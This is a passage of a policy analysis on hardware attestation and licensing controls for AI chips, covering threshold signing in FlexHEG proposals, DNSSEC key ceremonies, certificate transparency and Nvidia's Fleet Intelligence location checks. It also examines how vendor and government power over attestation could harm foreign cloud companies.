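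Much of this argument concerns secret controls, which neither CNAS nor Petrie proposed. Under offline licensing, the owner would know about the restriction, and nobody would send the chip a command to stop. The parking-brake comparison still fits, because the owner could not use the chip without someone else's continued approval. Petrie's own warnings about stolen or deleted keys also support Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure.

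The statement could not settle China's concern, because Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs and could use an update to add a licence check to a chip that has no kill switch today. A Chinese operator could protect itself by refusing updates, but it would then miss security fixes. CNAS's security module would remove that option by blocking chips with outdated firmware.

Nvidia contrasted hardware controls with optional software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence met that description when customers could choose whether to install it. It no longer does for the foreign cloud companies that have to use it, because they know about it but have no choice.

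### From the H20 to the H200

The US later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Nvidia had to send the H200s through the US, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

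This time China's government held up most of the sales. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, after China began approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence but had to keep most outside the mainland.

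Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report from 18 November carried by Deccan Chronicle.

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. That makes it hard to say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the backdoor allegations. A government with that preference would have had reason to raise the allegations even if it did not believe them, though believing them would also have been a reason to avoid American chips.

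### The government behind the vendor

A foreign customer that trusts Nvidia still has to consider that the US government could force it to withhold firmware, revoke certificates or stop issuing licences, even if Nvidia opposes kill switches. Nvidia's software terms already let it drop a customer for legal reasons, and Huawei's new phones lost Google's certification because of a US order.

Washington repeatedly influenced Nvidia's choice of customers in 2026. After pressure from the US government, Nvidia reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia, sent inspectors to some sites and telephoned buyers to check that they were genuine businesses (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds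 by imposing strict limits*). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rules against Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips (Wright, 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*).

All of these measures restricted who could buy or rent chips, but did not disable chips that customers already had. With offline licensing, the US could use a similar order to stop a foreign data centre within days, without the host country's cooperation.

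Petrie's advice to keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but it would not reassure a foreign buyer if the regulator were American. The US government could then refuse a renewal without having to order Nvidia to do it. The buyer's government could ask to hold the signing key instead, but then the US could no longer count on the licence to switch off chips that the buyer had passed on to China.

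## Proposals in which no single party holds the keys

The US and a foreign buyer could also share control of the signing key, so that neither government could license a chip alone. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), published a few months after Petrie's design for offline licences, suggests that AI chips should accept new rules only if a set number of authorised parties have signed them. Three reports in 2025 developed the idea, known as FlexHEG, for rivals that might agree to limit AI but could not find an inspector both sides trusted.

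Sharing control of a key among several parties makes it harder to approve a false claim, but it can also make it easier to block a true one, depending on how many signatures the chip requires.

### A second processor in a sealed case

FlexHEG puts a small guarantee processor next to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run above an agreed size.

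If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would make the device erase its private keys. They could also ruin the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger them remotely.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers which parts of this design data centres could install sooner. A modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor, because much of the traffic between servers already passes through network cards. If the aim were only to check how owners had used their chips, seals and cameras could replace the self-destructing enclosure. They would reveal tampering but could not stop an owner who no longer cared about getting caught.

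The guarantee processor's design would be public. The processor is much simpler than an AI chip, so a company like Nvidia could let outsiders examine it without revealing its main trade secrets. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

Countries that still suspected a backdoor could each supply a processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device that contains one processor from each of two rival blocs and locks if the processors' outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the two blocs would not collude.

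### Who approves a change

Consumer devices typically accept any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. A FlexHEG device would hold the public keys of several approvers, installed during assembly, and would load an update only if it carried valid signatures from enough of them. Petrie and Aarne recommend this "so that no single actor could unilaterally impose excessive restrictions".

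The reports leave open who the approvers would be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows anyone "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". Aarne and Petrie work through an example in which a few major states or blocs must all sign every change. Smaller states could share one seat, but each would have little influence. If a country had no seat, its competitors would decide what passes, as GrapheneOS fears would happen to it under Unified Attestation.

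| Power | FlexHEG with shared control |
|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | Not settled |
| Approving software | The approvers, jointly |
| Revoking keys | The enclosure erases the keys after tampering; other cases are not settled |
| Running the verifier | The guarantee processor checks the computation, and whoever receives its signed statement checks the signature |
| Setting the terms of access | The states or companies that agree on the rules |

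The first row matters most for preventing forgery. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed safeguards for production, including cameras, background checks and independent testing, but their list does not cover who would certify each device's key. If the manufacturer alone certified the keys, it could still certify a fake device, no matter how many states had to approve the firmware.

### Three of five or five of five

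Suppose n parties hold keys, and a chip accepts a statement once k of them have signed it. This is threshold signing. At least k holders must collude to approve something false. To block something true, enough holders must refuse that fewer than k remain, which takes

n − k + 1

holders. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. With five holders and three required signatures, two refusals still leave three holders who can sign.

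Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of signing something false and a 5% chance of refusing to sign something true.

| Signatures required | Holders needed to approve something false | Chance of a false approval | Holders needed to block something true | Chance of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
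| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

A 3-of-5 rule makes both kinds of misuse, false approvals and wrongful refusals, much rarer than they are with a single holder. A 5-of-5 rule almost eliminates false approvals, but it makes wrongful refusals more than four times as common as with a single holder, because any one of the five can block an approval.

The number of holders needed to approve something false and the number needed to block something true always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of holders. With five holders, requiring one more signature therefore means that false approval takes one more holder and blocking takes one fewer. Adding holders can raise both numbers. Under a 5-of-9 rule, both are five.

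Real governments are not independent of one another. If three of five key holders belonged to an alliance and always voted together, they could approve or block any change under a 3-of-5 rule. Under a 5-of-5 rule, they could block a change but not approve one on their own.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, three holders could also remove the other two, because Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who approves later updates. Petrie and colleagues had listed the implications of this among their open questions in 2024. Requiring every holder's signature would protect each holder from being removed against their will, but it would also give each one a veto over updates.

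The harm from a party's refusal to sign depends on what the chip does without the signature. If the chip keeps running under the old rules, a refusal only prevents change. If its firmware or licence expires, a refusal shuts it down. If the signature is for revoking a key, a refusal protects the chip's owner. A treaty could therefore require many signatures to revoke a key and only a few to renew a licence.

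Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for operating licences, in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. An owner's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. But a single friendly state could keep smuggled chips running.

The same arithmetic applies to processors from different manufacturers. If a device has two processors and both must agree, one faulty or malicious processor can lock the device. With three processors and a two-thirds vote, the other two can overrule it.

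### When the approvers disagree

Suppose three approving blocs must all sign each firmware update, and each version works for three months. If they cannot agree on the next version, every chip will stop when the current one expires. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the current version, to prevent any one of them from "holding the entire system hostage".

If an extension needs two signatures, two blocs can still threaten to withhold their signatures and make demands of the third. If it needs only one, a bloc can cheat by joining the others in signing stricter rules, then secretly extending the old rules for chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips could not detect that stricter rules existed.

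Inspectors could request an attestation from every chip showing which version it is running, but the bloc might claim that the hidden chips had been lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

A veto would be especially dangerous if one approver found a way around the rules on its own chips. It could refuse to sign a fix and remain the only one free of the restrictions. If the others' firmware was about to expire and an extension needed that approver's signature, it could also disable their chips by refusing to sign.

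Some people might still welcome a veto. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the argument that AI development affects all of humanity and should go ahead only if every major power agrees. They suggest a veto would be easier to accept if it covered research but not the chips that run existing services.

A baseline could protect an owner caught in such a dispute. When a chip's firmware expired, the chip would return to a set of permanently approved uses, which might include any computation on a small cluster. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. They also warn that if the baseline software had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the chip owners' cooperation.

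### When nobody trusts the chip's designer

FlexHEG assumes that rivals could agree on a new design. They might instead have to use chips that one side has already designed and built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a case in which the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user may all be colluding to deceive an inspector from another country.

The designer could cheat by keeping copies of the chips' private keys, signing firmware that reported false results, or supplying reference values that matched such firmware. The paper calls secure key generation a challenge but gives no specific method for it. For firmware, it recommends revoking the designer's signing key. The inspector might then take over the power to approve software.

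If only the inspector held the signing key, the designer could not sign a dishonest update. But an American inspector could then withhold a security fix from Chinese data centres, or a Chinese inspector could withhold one from American data centres. Threshold signing could prevent either side from having sole control by requiring both to approve each update, though either could still block one.

Reference values are easier to share. The inspector and the inspected country could run a compliant startup together, on hardware that protects each side's secrets, and record the measurements so that neither has to accept the designer's list.

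The inspector would also need to check the hardware. Laboratories can take a chip apart and scan it layer by layer, and they could save time by working on several copies at once. Matching the scans to the published design remains one of the paper's open research problems. Even a perfect match would not rule out a backdoor in the design itself.

The paper also describes a form of licensing in which an inspector could count licences but not refuse them. The inspected country would set aside a few of its own chips to issue licences to the rest, and the inspector would count the licences by monitoring all communication with those few chips. The country would still have to protect the licensing chips from sabotage, so the paper suggests keeping spares in highly secure places.

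A treaty could rely less on keys if it allowed more inspections. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say the main security issue in remote location checks is protecting the chip's private key. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

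### Processors with two signatures

AMD has already sold processors that divided the power to issue keys. Early versions of its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which protects virtual machines from a cloud operator, had a platform key with two signatures. One came from an AMD-certified key in the chip, and the other came from the processor's owner, who could use their own root key.

A customer who checked both signatures learned that the processor was a genuine AMD product and that it belonged to a particular cloud company. Someone who bought the same model could not impersonate that company because they lacked its signature, and AMD could not do so alone either.

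The arrangement did less to prevent a party from refusing to certify a processor. A customer who insisted on both signatures was applying a 2-of-2 rule, so either AMD or the processor's owner could block acceptance by declining to sign. AMD dropped the owner's signature in a later version, SEV-SNP, and alone certifies its attestation keys. Intel's DCAP gave customers control of the verifier but likewise kept Intel's root of trust.

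Two open-source projects give owners a role in newer chips. One is Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The chip vendor signs Caliptra's firmware and the owner can sign it too, so an owner can refuse an update that the vendor has approved. The owner can also add its own randomness to the chip, which then derives a second identity key that the owner can certify.

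Google and its partners started the other project, OpenTitan, which lets a chip's owner install keys for approving software. According to Gloria Z, some of these open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests extending OpenTitan or Caliptra to make the guarantee processor.

An open design lets outsiders look for flaws, but it does not determine who signs the certificates. A company could build Caliptra into its chips and remain the only one able to certify them as genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors would have to confirm that an open root of trust controlled the rest of the chip and was not a decoy.

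### The internet's key ceremonies

The internet has relied on a shared procedure for one of its most important keys since 2010. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC signs the answers so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Trust in these signatures depends on a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the private half of that key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the US.

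ICANN normally uses the key at four public ceremonies a year. Under its 2010 arrangement, ICANN assigned seven volunteers from around the world to each site, and each held the key to a deposit box containing a smart card. Activating the device took three cards, so five volunteers would have had to refuse before a ceremony was blocked. ICANN streams the ceremonies and publishes the recordings, which makes it hard to use the key for anything not in the script.

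Seven other volunteers held pieces of a secret that protected the backups, and any five could recover it. A common way to split a secret is to hide it as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis and give each person one other point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. With only k − 1 points, every value of the secret remains possible.

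When enough people combine their pieces of a secret, the whole secret exists in one place, where somebody could copy it. FlexHEG's approvers would avoid this danger because each would sign with a separate key.

The ceremonies also show how an emergency can weaken a threshold. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN. Its staff held a smaller ceremony, which the volunteers could watch online, and produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. For that ceremony, the staff had everything they needed to use the key on their own.

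Rival governments would probably want stronger separation than ICANN provides. ICANN uses only one root key, and both sites that hold it are under American jurisdiction. A treaty body could place devices with separate keys in several countries and have the chips require signatures from a minimum number of them.

### Public logs

Websites use certificates too, and hundreds of organisations can issue them. In 2011, hackers broke into one of these issuers, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other websites. Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Since 2018, its Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in these logs. Website owners can search them for certificates they never requested.

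Each log stores certificates in a tree of hashes. It hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it signs. If the log later changes or removes a certificate, the final hash no longer matches the signed one. Proving that one certificate is among about a million takes 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

A similar log for AI chips could list every device key that a manufacturer certified. If Nvidia sold 500,000 chips of some model and the log contained 500,100 keys, someone would have to explain the extra 100 keys. A third party, such as the operator that CSET wants for location checks, could run the log. But verifiers would have to reject any key not in the log, because otherwise a forger could leave the false key out.

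The log would not prevent a refusal, and neither would the software logs that the Trusted Computing Group recommends. If it also listed revocations and the reasons for them, a refused owner could compare its treatment with that of others and use this to support a complaint, though somebody would still have to hear the complaint. Whoever decided which logs to accept would also gain some power, as browser makers have with website certificates.

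### Where the keys are made

All of these arrangements depend on a factory, which could build something other than the published design or install the wrong approvers' keys. Gloria Z is encouraged by the progress of open designs but notes that fabrication and supply chains remain quite opaque. She argues that having an auditor watch the manufacturing "only transfers the trust requirement to the auditor".

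Aarne and Petrie would have representatives of each major bloc watch the production lines, and would send chips to randomly chosen testing facilities. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they sample a share p of the devices and m devices are compromised, the chance of including at least one of the bad devices is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. The chance of finding a single compromised device would be 0.1%. Sampling would therefore be a good defence against a country that wanted to train a large model in secret, because it would need many compromised chips, but a poor defence against theft, since Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

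Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving a private key from tiny physical differences in the enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls. The factory would not have to generate the key and copy it in, and opening the enclosure would change the mesh and destroy the key. But someone would still have to record the matching public key and certify that it belonged to a genuine device.

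The approvers could share that job by each signing the public keys of new chips. A false device would then need several false signatures. But if every approver had to sign, any one of them could block a rival's new chips before they left the factory.

Threshold signing protects the keys used to approve or certify devices, but not the key inside each device. Physical attacks have extracted attestation keys from current server processors, and a thief with such a key would not need the approvers' signatures. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent such thefts, but Petrie and colleagues were unsure how hard it would be for a government to defeat existing enclosures.

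Gloria Z lists vendors' control of chip keys among the problems with no settled solution. She thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on vendors based in one country. Adding vendors from other countries would help if an inspector could compare their results. But if each vendor certified only its own chips, it could still forge reports for them or refuse to certify them.

FlexHEG is also some way from deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that data centres could have it within two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, it might take roughly four to eight years for those chips to replace older ones in advanced AI development. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an early agreement might have to use commercial chips made without international supervision, while governments examined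 the designs and took some of the chips apart.

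## Which vendor powers carry over to AI chips

In five of the eight cases, one company holds all or nearly all of the five vendor powers. The exceptions are PC games, offline licensing and FlexHEG.

| Case | Issues keys | Approves software | Revokes keys | Runs the verifier | Sets the terms | Who was or could be refused | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM checks in PC games | TPM makers | Epic, for Fortnite on Linux | Presumably TPM makers | Microsoft, for Black Ops 7 | The game companies | Owners of older PCs; many Linux users | Change the PC's settings; ask a distribution to apply to Epic |
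| Original Intel SGX | Intel | Intel | Intel | Intel | Intel | Developers without a licence; later, owners of 4K Blu-ray discs | Review by Intel; none for disc owners |
| Google Play Integrity | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google | GrapheneOS users; buyers of new Huawei phones | Ask each app's developer to accept another check |
| Widevine in browsers | Google | Google | Presumably Google | Google's module | Google | The developer of Metastream | None beyond asking Google again |
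| Nvidia's attestation service | Nvidia | Nvidia, for firmware and drivers | Nvidia | Nvidia or the customer | Nvidia | Owners of some repaired GPUs; customers whose licence Nvidia ends | A bug report; a California court |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia | Nvidia, for firmware and drivers | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | Cloud companies outside the US | None announced |
| Offline licensing | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Presumably the manufacturer | The chip, using licences from a regulator | The regulator | Operators whose licences the regulator does not renew | Whatever the law provides |
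| FlexHEG | Not settled | The approvers, jointly | Mostly not settled | The guarantee processor and whoever receives its statement | The states or companies that agree on the rules | Countries without a seat; any country, if another has a veto | Perhaps a baseline of permitted uses |

### Similar keys, less say over software

An H100 proves its identity with certificates that lead up to Nvidia's root certificate, much as a Pixel phone's lead up to Google's. In both cases, the owner depends on one company to certify the device and not to revoke the certificate. The vendor's powers to certify and revoke carry over to AI chips almost unchanged. The vendor also keeps these powers when a different party does the verification, as Intel's server customers found.

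The vendor's power to approve software is narrower on a GPU than on a phone. Google's verdict covers a phone's whole operating system, so Google can exclude a competing one. Nvidia approves the GPU's firmware and driver, but customers can run any model or program they like. GPU firmware also has no well-known independent replacement comparable to GrapheneOS, which replaces a phone's stock Android. Nvidia's competitors make other chips or rent out GPUs, so if Nvidia wanted to harm them, it would be more likely to use its certificates, verifier or contracts than its power to approve software.

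### The precedents that supporters cite

Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) point to consumer devices as proof that the technology works. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres, and the use of TPMs to stop cheating in video games.

These examples show that companies can run such checks on a very large scale. They are weaker evidence that AI chips could resist a government, and CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

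The examples also differ in who can overrule whom. Google owns the chips in its data centres, decides what they should run and acts on the result, so it isn't controlling anyone else's device. On an iPhone, Apple decides which apps count as unauthorised, and the phone's owner has to accept that decision. A Malaysian cloud company that must run Nvidia's tool is in much the same position as the iPhone's owner.

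CNAS compares Apple's Secure Enclave and the Clipper Chip on privacy and security. It praises the Secure Enclave, a security module that accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems, and criticises the Clipper Chip for its government backdoor. But a system could do well on both criteria and still let its vendor shut out a competitor.

One mechanism on CNAS's list, "bandwidth bottlenecking", would extend the seller's control beyond the sale. Only a certain number of chips could exchange data at high speed, and the exporter could update the limit. CNAS wants to stop untrusted buyers from training advanced models while leaving them free to do other work. A seller that controlled the limit could also charge customers to raise it.

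CNAS makes a better case when it compares checks with export controls that lack them. The US cannot reliably tell who has an exported chip, so its controls also restrict honest buyers. Checks could let some of them buy chips they would otherwise be denied, just as Epic's new checks will let some Linux users play Fortnite. Buyers benefit when a check replaces a restriction, but for now foreign cloud companies face both Fleet Intelligence and the new licence requirements.

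### How much customers depend on Nvidia

A vendor's refusal does more harm when there are few other suppliers. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, up 110% from a year earlier and equal to 93% of the company's revenue.

Nvidia's profit margin suggests that its customers have limited alternatives. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts the gross margin at 74.8%, which means that customers paid on average about four times what the products cost Nvidia to supply. Better chips or a shortage could explain much of that margin, but either would also make it hard for customers to switch vendors.

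Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter, which may mean its advantage is shrinking a little. It still expects revenue of about $130 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China.

### Nvidia's other interests

Nvidia sells chips, and its DGX Cloud also competes with some of the companies that Fleet Intelligence checks. The revenue categories in secwatch.observer's summary do not show how large DGX Cloud is.

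Nvidia also spent $58.1 billion on stock in other AI companies in nine months, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (2026). An analyst warned that this left Nvidia "double exposed" if the AI boom slowed. The total includes companies that aren't neoclouds, but LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also set up financing to help neoclouds buy its chips. If a neocloud that Nvidia had financed failed a location check, Nvidia could lose both a customer and some of its investment.

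LeMagIT adds that these arrangements could expose Nvidia to an antitrust lawsuit. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) says the US Justice Department's years-long investigation of Nvidia covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it put pressure on buyers. In September 2026 officials were reportedly also examining a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed the chip company Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) says officials are looking at whether Nvidia did this to avoid an antitrust review.

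In October the department asked whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models, would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Google already combines a distribution point, the Play Store, with a verifier, Play Integrity, and gives better terms of access to developers who use both. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open, and nothing suggests that it plans to connect the platform to attestation.

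France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is also investigating Nvidia and said in July that its work was almost complete, according to Stanciuc's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). On 4 December the authority announced in *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) that France was hosting a summit of G7 competition authorities on the key inputs for AI.

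The reported questions do not concern attestation, and neither government has published a finding against Nvidia. But the question about pressure on buyers is relevant to Fleet Intelligence, since some customers have to use the tool. A competition authority could ask whether Nvidia collects more data through it than an export check requires.

### Customers who can bargain, sue or leave

Nvidia has less power over its largest customers than device makers have over consumers. Hyperscale companies, which run the biggest clouds, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its quarterly data-centre revenue. Nvidia relies heavily on their business, and some, such as Google, design their own AI chips. Large buyers of server processors persuaded Intel to let them run their own verifiers, and Nvidia's largest customers could probably win similar concessions.

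Most of those companies don't have to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement applies to neoclouds outside the US, so it should cover Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, but not its American competitor CoreWeave. Both are already receiving Nvidia's newest systems. Spending by neoclouds, industry and other businesses combined nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia needs neoclouds as a group, but it may be able to replace any one of them.

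A neocloud could sue, but Nvidia's software licence would require it to do so in California. It could also buy competing AI chips from AMD, but its own customers might want Nvidia GPUs, and switching would not free it from US export controls. It would also depend on AMD's root instead of Nvidia's, unless AMD let someone else certify its AI chips.

Governments have more influence if they can do without the chips. China, which has its own chip industry, could hold up most deliveries of the H200. Malaysia has no comparable industry. The claim that buyers can protect themselves is therefore convincing for hyperscale companies and China, but much less so for a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur.

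### One company to supervise

Another objection is that a regulator can supervise Nvidia more easily than it can chase smugglers. CNAS points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Nvidia cannot disappear as a shell company can, and it needs export licences from the Commerce Department. At the Senate hearing in December, Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records related to the inquiry, "no matter how tangential", according to Hendrix's transcript.

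US government supervision of Nvidia mainly protects against leniency, because the government wants to catch smugglers. It does less for a foreign company that Nvidia wrongly reports. BIS exists to enforce export controls, so it has little reason to defend a Malaysian business against an American one. GrapheneOS users in Europe can at least complain to a regulator that is supposed to protect them from Google, though complaining has not got them a passing attestation verdict.

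The US government also has interests in Nvidia's business. It collected a 25% tariff on the H200 chips Nvidia sold to China. Elizabeth Warren alleged at the hearing that Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from selling out the country. Huang resigned as chief executive in November but soon returned, and a House Republican called it inappropriate for President Trump to intervene on his behalf, according to a headline from ABC News, which also published *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

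Nvidia is forming a national security team of people with government experience, who will work with the intelligence community. Closer contact may help both sides find smuggled chips, but it won't reassure a foreign company that wants the US government to investigate a complaint against Nvidia.

### Checks that only report

Fleet Intelligence cannot currently slow down or stop a GPU, which is the best reason to doubt the analogy with consumer devices. A neocloud that wrongly fails a check can keep serving its customers while it disputes the result, whereas a phone owner whose bank starts requiring Play Integrity may lose access to the bank's app the same day.

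A report can still seriously harm the company, because BIS might refuse its next licence or Nvidia might decline its next order. But a person has to make those decisions, which gives the company some time to explain a slow connection or a GPU that is out for repair. It would lose that protection if Nvidia or BIS let the results decide sales or licences automatically.

### Refusing rivals and passing paying customers

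A self-interested verifier can wrongly reject a competitor or approve a customer that should fail. The consumer cases show signs of both.

Even an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone does not qualify for Google's default Play Integrity label, and Google turned down Maddock's application for Widevine. Google made both decisions alone, though neither proves that it wanted to hurt a competitor.

The same companies have been lenient with established partners. Google lets certified phones keep the default label with patches that are years old, and Intel postponed enforcing security updates after partners objected. The companies had good reason to be lenient, since strict rules would have cut off many honest people. GrapheneOS has a similar case for an exception but far fewer users.

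Nvidia may have a motive to refuse DGX Cloud's competitors, but there is no known case of it doing so. There are stronger signs that it has been lenient with Megaspeed, though this is also unproven. On 1 December, Huang told House members that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to ABC News. Two days later, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that he "did not believe" Megaspeed had been diverting chips, but that recent media reports had raised more questions. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

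The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the smuggling investigation, and sources told ABC News that the company is not its subject. The antitrust inquiry is separate, and in November there was no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang, as 杨 reported in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (2026), citing Semafor.

An honest verifier can also miss a smuggler. CNAS describes a reported case in which a shell company in Malaysia ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Outsiders would need a verifier's records to tell whether it had made a mistake or deliberately ignored the smuggling.

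A simple calculation shows how the same self-interest can produce both failures. Suppose a neocloud wants to order $2 billion of GPUs, but some of its existing ones are missing. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would give up $1.5 billion by reporting the company and losing the order. If Nvidia says nothing and the company turns out to be a smuggler, suppose that fines and new restrictions cost Nvidia $10 billion. If p is the probability that the company is smuggling, saying nothing is cheaper for Nvidia when

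p × $10 billion < $1.5 billion,

which means when p is below 15%.

| Situation | What Nvidia loses by reporting | When reporting becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | $1.5 billion | Above a 15% chance of smuggling |
| Nvidia also has a $500 million stake, which would become worthless | $2 billion | Above a 20% chance |
| GPUs are scarce and another customer takes the order at the same price | Nothing | At any suspicion |

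Nvidia would therefore stay silent about an ordinary customer with a 10% chance of being a smuggler, but in a shortage it would report a company with only a 1% chance. The calculation leaves out the losses to an honest company that is reported.

A larger penalty would not fix this. If missing a smuggler cost Nvidia $20 billion, it would report any ordinary customer it thought had more than a 7.5% chance of smuggling, so it would catch more smugglers but also accuse more honest companies. To reduce wrongful reports, regulators could make Nvidia compensate those companies or let them appeal. A verifier that sold no chips and owned no stakes would not lose an order by reporting a company, though it would still need some reason to avoid false accusations.

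### Conditions for inheriting the powers

In the consumer cases, a vendor's control did the most harm when four conditions came together:

1. Attestation was compulsory for something people needed, such as a government identity app.
2. The service accepted only one verifier.
3. Failure had automatic consequences, without anyone looking at the particular case.
4. Nobody outside the vendor could hear an appeal.

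Removing any one of these would weaken the vendor's position. Website visitors who cannot pass reCAPTCHA's phone check can currently solve a puzzle instead, and the holdback in Google's browser proposal was meant to keep attestation optional in a similar way. Yuh and Swissquote accept GrapheneOS because they use a second kind of check.

| Condition | Fleet Intelligence | Third-party location system | Offline licensing | FlexHEG |
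|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes, for neoclouds outside the US | If BIS requires it | Yes, on chips with the licence check | If a treaty or law requires it |
| One accepted verifier | Yes, Nvidia | Probably, unless BIS certifies several | Yes, if there is one licensing authority | No single vendor, but one approver may have a veto |
| Automatic consequences | None announced | Not in CSET's proposal | Yes | If firmware expires or blocks certain uses |
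| No outside appeal | None announced | BIS could provide one | Depends on the law | Not settled |

Fleet Intelligence clearly meets the first two conditions and, so far, appears to meet the fourth. It would also meet the third, without any change to the chips, if Nvidia's sales system blocked orders from every neocloud that failed a check. BIS could prevent this by requiring a person to review each failure before Nvidia acted on it. BIS could also accept a site inspection by an independent company as an alternative to Nvidia's result.

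Under a third-party location system, another operator would run the verifier, but Nvidia would still hold the keys. The new operator could also abuse its position. If BIS certified two operators with separate landmark servers, a neocloud that failed one operator's check could ask the other for a second measurement.

Offline licensing comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because a chip without a licence stops computing. In Petrie's design, the regulator would hold most of this control. CNAS's earlier proposal would also let the manufacturer issue licences, which would give Nvidia more power over a customer's GPUs than Google has over a Pixel.

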